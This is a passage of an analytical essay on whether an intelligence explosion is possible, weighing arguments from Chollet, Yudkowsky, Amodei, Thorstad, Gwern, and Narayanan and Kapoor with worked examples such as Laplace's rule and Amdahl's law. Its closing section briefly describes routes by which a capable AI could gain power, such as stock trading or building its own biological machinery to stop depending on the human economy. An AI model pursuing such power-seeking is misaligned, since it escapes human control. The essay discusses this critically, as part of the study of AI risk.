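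The Moon example also supports part of Chollet's case. Yudkowsky remarks that someone in 1517 would not have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, but people in 1517 had essentially the same brains as people today. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish individual intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. They note that human intelligence has not changed much. The human brain clearly matters, since chimpanzees have never developed comparable technology, but reaching the Moon also took knowledge accumulated over many generations.

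Chollet later supplied better evidence of human specialisation. *On the Measure of Intelligence* reports that people find close to the shortest route in small travelling salesman problems, probably because the task resembles navigation. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. People are also excellent at packing two-dimensional shapes, worse at packing three-dimensional ones, and unable to pack four-dimensional ones. A designer who relies on human judgement will therefore do well on some engineering problems and badly on others that are just as hard for a computer.

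Even so, Chollet called it "remarkable" that abilities shaped by a few ancestral environments also let people play the piano and solve linear algebra problems. He saw no reason why human efficiency at learning should be the upper limit. By 2019, the two men disagreed more about what a better brain could achieve without a new environment and culture than about whether human ability is broad.

Yudkowsky's main example on that question is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that surpassed all human players of Go after three days of playing against itself, without learning from human games. Its success refutes the idea that a machine must always absorb a culture's knowledge before it can exceed it. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play and score millions of games without waiting for results from the outside world. A machine could not teach itself biology this way unless it already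 had an accurate simulation of living things.

### Coin flips and free lunches

Chollet's essay cited the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all search procedures perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, as proof that general intelligence cannot exist. Yudkowsky replied with an example about predicting coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula, starts by assuming that every possible bias of the coin is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the predicted probability of heads is

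(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

It starts at one half and rises to five sixths after four heads in a row.

The size of the free lunch can be calculated. A forecaster who gives probability p to the outcome that occurs loses log₂(1/p) bits, so someone who always predicts 50 per cent loses one bit on every coin flip. The table shows the expected loss over 1,000 flips.

| Source of the flips | Always predicting 50% | Laplace's rule |
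|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 bits | 1,004 bits |
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 1,000 bits | 846 bits |
| Coin that always lands heads | 1,000 bits | 10 bits |
| Strict alternation of heads and tails | 1,000 bits | 1,005 bits |

The theorem describes a world like a series of fair coin flips, where every sequence is equally likely. Trying to learn from experience in that world uses about 4 extra bits per 1,000, but it can save 990 bits per 1,000 in a world with a simple regularity.

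Laplace's rule cannot detect alternating heads and tails, which a person would probably notice within a dozen flips. A person is therefore a more general predictor than the rule, in the sense of doing well on more of the patterns that actually occur.

The theorem does not support Chollet's original claim, because a designer needs an advantage only on problems that arise in this world. In 2019 Chollet wrote that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution of problems, which practical tasks in our universe do not follow. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that intelligence is optimised only for worlds with regularities.

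The theorem does little to support Yudkowsky's argument either. It implies that people owe their broad abilities to assumptions that happen to suit the world, but it does not show how much more a machine could gain from better assumptions. Chollet describes such assumptions, the knowledge built into the human mind, as the source of its power to learn, not a restriction on it.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, still use the theorem to argue against the goal of fully general AI. They add that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But Goldblum and colleagues found that real data from very different fields share a good deal of structure, so energy spent learning one task can also help with many others.

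Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have defended the generality of the brain on other grounds, arguing that it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Gwern had earlier made a similar point by imagining an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant might come to understand human civilisation in some sense, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and no such ant will ever exist. What a brain could learn in principle is therefore a poor guide to what a designer can do before a deadline.

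Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can quickly learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and they do not expect specialised machines to be weak. They deny that Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, is good at chess by any objective standard, since ordinary computers play much better. They see human specialisation as a reason to think that machines can surpass people in many fields.

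### Five limits on what intelligence can achieve

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, moved the argument from minds to the world around them in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. Economists ask the same question about labour and machinery, since an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei identified five factors that could become the limit when intelligence is abundant:

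- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity and chaos.** Some systems are nearly impossible to predict far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and institutions slow down even technologies that work well.
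- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence will make a signal travel faster than light.

More computing power does especially little to improve forecasts of chaotic systems. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, reducing the initial error to a thousandth of its size extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. A faster computer may not achieve even that, because much of the initial error comes from measurement.

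The effect of slow experiments follows from a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Let f be the share of a project's time that nobody can shorten, and let s be the speed-up of the rest. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If f is 20 per cent and everything else goes a thousand times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.0008), or about 4.98. A tenfold speed-up of the same work would make the project about 3.6 times faster, and no speed-up of that work could make it more than five times faster. In a project with 80 weeks of thinking and 20 weeks of experiments, speeding up the thinking a thousandfold cuts it to about 13 hours, but the experiments still take 20 weeks.

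### Choosing better experiments

The formula assumes that the experiments stay the same. Amodei points out that AI could also design better experiments and learn more from a first round, so that the second can focus on the important questions. If better choices cut the experiments in the 100-week project to 5 weeks, the project would take just over 5 weeks. That is almost 20 times faster than at first, and about four times faster than quicker thinking alone could make it.

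Yudkowsky's estimates for AI research depend on this kind of change. He guessed that processors a thousand times faster would speed up the research by a factor of 5 at most, while researchers with brains a thousand times faster might speed it up by a factor of 50. Neither figure comes from data. If the work stayed the same, a 50-fold gain would require everything except thinking to take up less than 2 per cent of the time. That is hard to believe of a field that relies so heavily on computing, but Yudkowsky expected the faster researchers to switch to smaller experiments that need less of it.

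Simulation can replace some experiments. Vinge observed that animals mostly adapt through natural selection, with the world as the test, whereas people can try ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. He expected machines to extend this advantage. However, a simulation has to be accurate to be useful, and the data needed to make it accurate may come from the slow experiments it is supposed to replace. Some waits are also unavoidable, since a trial that has to measure patients' health after five years takes five years, even if no other trial is needed.

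Amodei believes that greater intelligence will make it possible to get around many of the limits over time, for instance by developing laboratory methods that make animal experiments unnecessary. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a new technique, and that having more very talented researchers could raise this rate at least tenfold. His favourite example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.

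This suggests that ideas were scarce as well as data. But biologists at the time could not tell CRISPR from thousands of other curiosities that led nowhere. Amodei also notes that the same few researchers often make several major discoveries, which he takes as evidence of skill. Successful researchers also attract more money and better colleagues, so skill may not be the whole explanation. Amodei's company sells AI systems, which gives him a reason to be optimistic about their value.

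A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complained that Amodei describes AI at the level of the best humans, only faster and more numerous, without giving a reason for progress to stop there. Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself, but he thinks its effects on the world will grow more slowly than its intelligence because other factors will increasingly limit them.

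### Diminishing returns to research

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for a process in which machines design ever better machines. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) examines the claim that this process would quickly make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that this would take extraordinary growth, so the claim should require extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In one of Bostrom's models, it takes less than 18 months. Growth that looks unstoppable can also slow down. A model published in 1960 extended the trend in world population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

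He expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the pace of improvement only by spending far more on research.

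These figures are good evidence of diminishing returns, but diminishing returns do not by themselves prevent an explosion. Suppose that each doubling of a machine's intelligence also doubles the research it can do in a month, but that ideas become harder to find, so each doubling requires more research than the last. If it requires 1.5 times as much, it takes only three-quarters as long, and progress accelerates. If it requires 2.5 times as much, it takes 25 per cent longer, and progress slows.

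Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the return on reinvested intelligence as the key issue. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines whether returns to software research are greater or less than one. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the same kind of threshold.

By this standard, Thorstad's chip example supports his argument less than it seems to. Chip capacity doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times over the period. An 18-fold fall in research productivity over 21 doublings means each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. Progress would have accelerated dramatically if the amount of research had doubled along with chip capacity, but people did most of the research, and their number did not double with each generation of chips.

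The case for an explosion therefore depends on AI replacing those people, and on hardware or software gains producing equal gains in research ability. Thorstad is right to question the second assumption. He asks what it could mean to say that machine intelligence has grown 33-millionfold (25 doublings) in fifty years.

An online *Summary* of his article says that even a small decline in research productivity becomes substantial over many cycles of self-improvement. At 15 per cent per doubling, after ten doublings the next one needs roughly four times as much research as the first. But ten doublings would also multiply the machine's intelligence by about a thousand, so the decline would matter only if research ability grew much more slowly than intelligence.

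The two sides do not always argue about the same prediction. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends the singularity hypothesis and defines the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. That could happen without any machine becoming a thousand times more intelligent than a person, so much of Thorstad's case against extreme growth would not apply to it.

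### When small advantages compound

Gwern accepts that returns to intelligence diminish but denies that the consequences must therefore be small. A fly has about 250,000 neurons and a house mouse 71 million, yet it would be hard to argue that the mouse is 284 times as intelligent. Humans, who have transformed the planet, have 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat. Elephants have not had a comparable effect, despite having three times as many neurons as humans. Gwern attributes this to the demands of their enormous bodies, but the example also shows that neuron count is not a sufficient measure of what an animal can do.

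A modest advantage can grow through repetition. Gwern compares Carlsen at his peak with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016. The difference in their ratings gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

In the historical chess data that Thompson and colleagues collected, ten times the computing power went with an expected score of about 80 per cent against the weaker program. By the same arithmetic, that gives a 94 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. A linear rise in rating can therefore turn an even contest into a nearly certain win.

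Advantages can also multiply across the stages of a project. If a design must pass five stages, and a better designer raises the chance of passing each by 10 per cent, the chance of passing all five rises by 61 per cent.

A small technical gain can raise profit substantially. Gwern gives the example of a shipping company whose profit is only a few per cent of its revenue. With revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million, cutting costs by 1 per cent raises profit from $3 million to almost $4 million. If competitors make the same saving, most of the gain may go to customers through lower prices.

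These examples show that a small improvement can matter, but the improvement itself is still small. A turbine that is 1 per cent more efficient might win every contract from its rivals, but the public would still get only about 1 per cent more electricity from the same fuel. Small advantages also compound only when there are repeated opportunities to use them. A slightly better designer of chess programs can have them play thousands of games, while a country builds very few nuclear power stations in a decade.

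### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that modern people have far more power than their distant ancestors because of knowledge and tools, not better brains. An AI system could be extremely capable and still have little power if people limited what it could control.

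*Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* distinguishes an individual's cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Arguments for a sudden intelligence explosion often move from the first to the second. A machine could be better than any single engineer at every mental task and still be worse at building computers than today's worldwide industry of engineers, factories and suppliers.

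One response is that a capable machine could use its abilities to gain power. Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently intelligent machine could make money on the stock market, or learn to design proteins so well that it could build its own biological machinery and stop depending on the human economy. Trading needs only an internet connection and some money. Building biological machinery also needs laboratories and materials, so the machine would face Amodei's limits until it had built that machinery.

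People may also hand over power voluntarily. Vinge thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so compelling that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He did not consider treaties that might change those incentives, but ordinary competition already pushes companies toward automation.

In design work, a system can have large effects with almost no power to act on its own. AlphaEvolve's formula for assigning jobs runs across all of Google's data centres, but Google's engineers chose the problem, limited in advance the damage a bad formula could do, tested the result and installed it.
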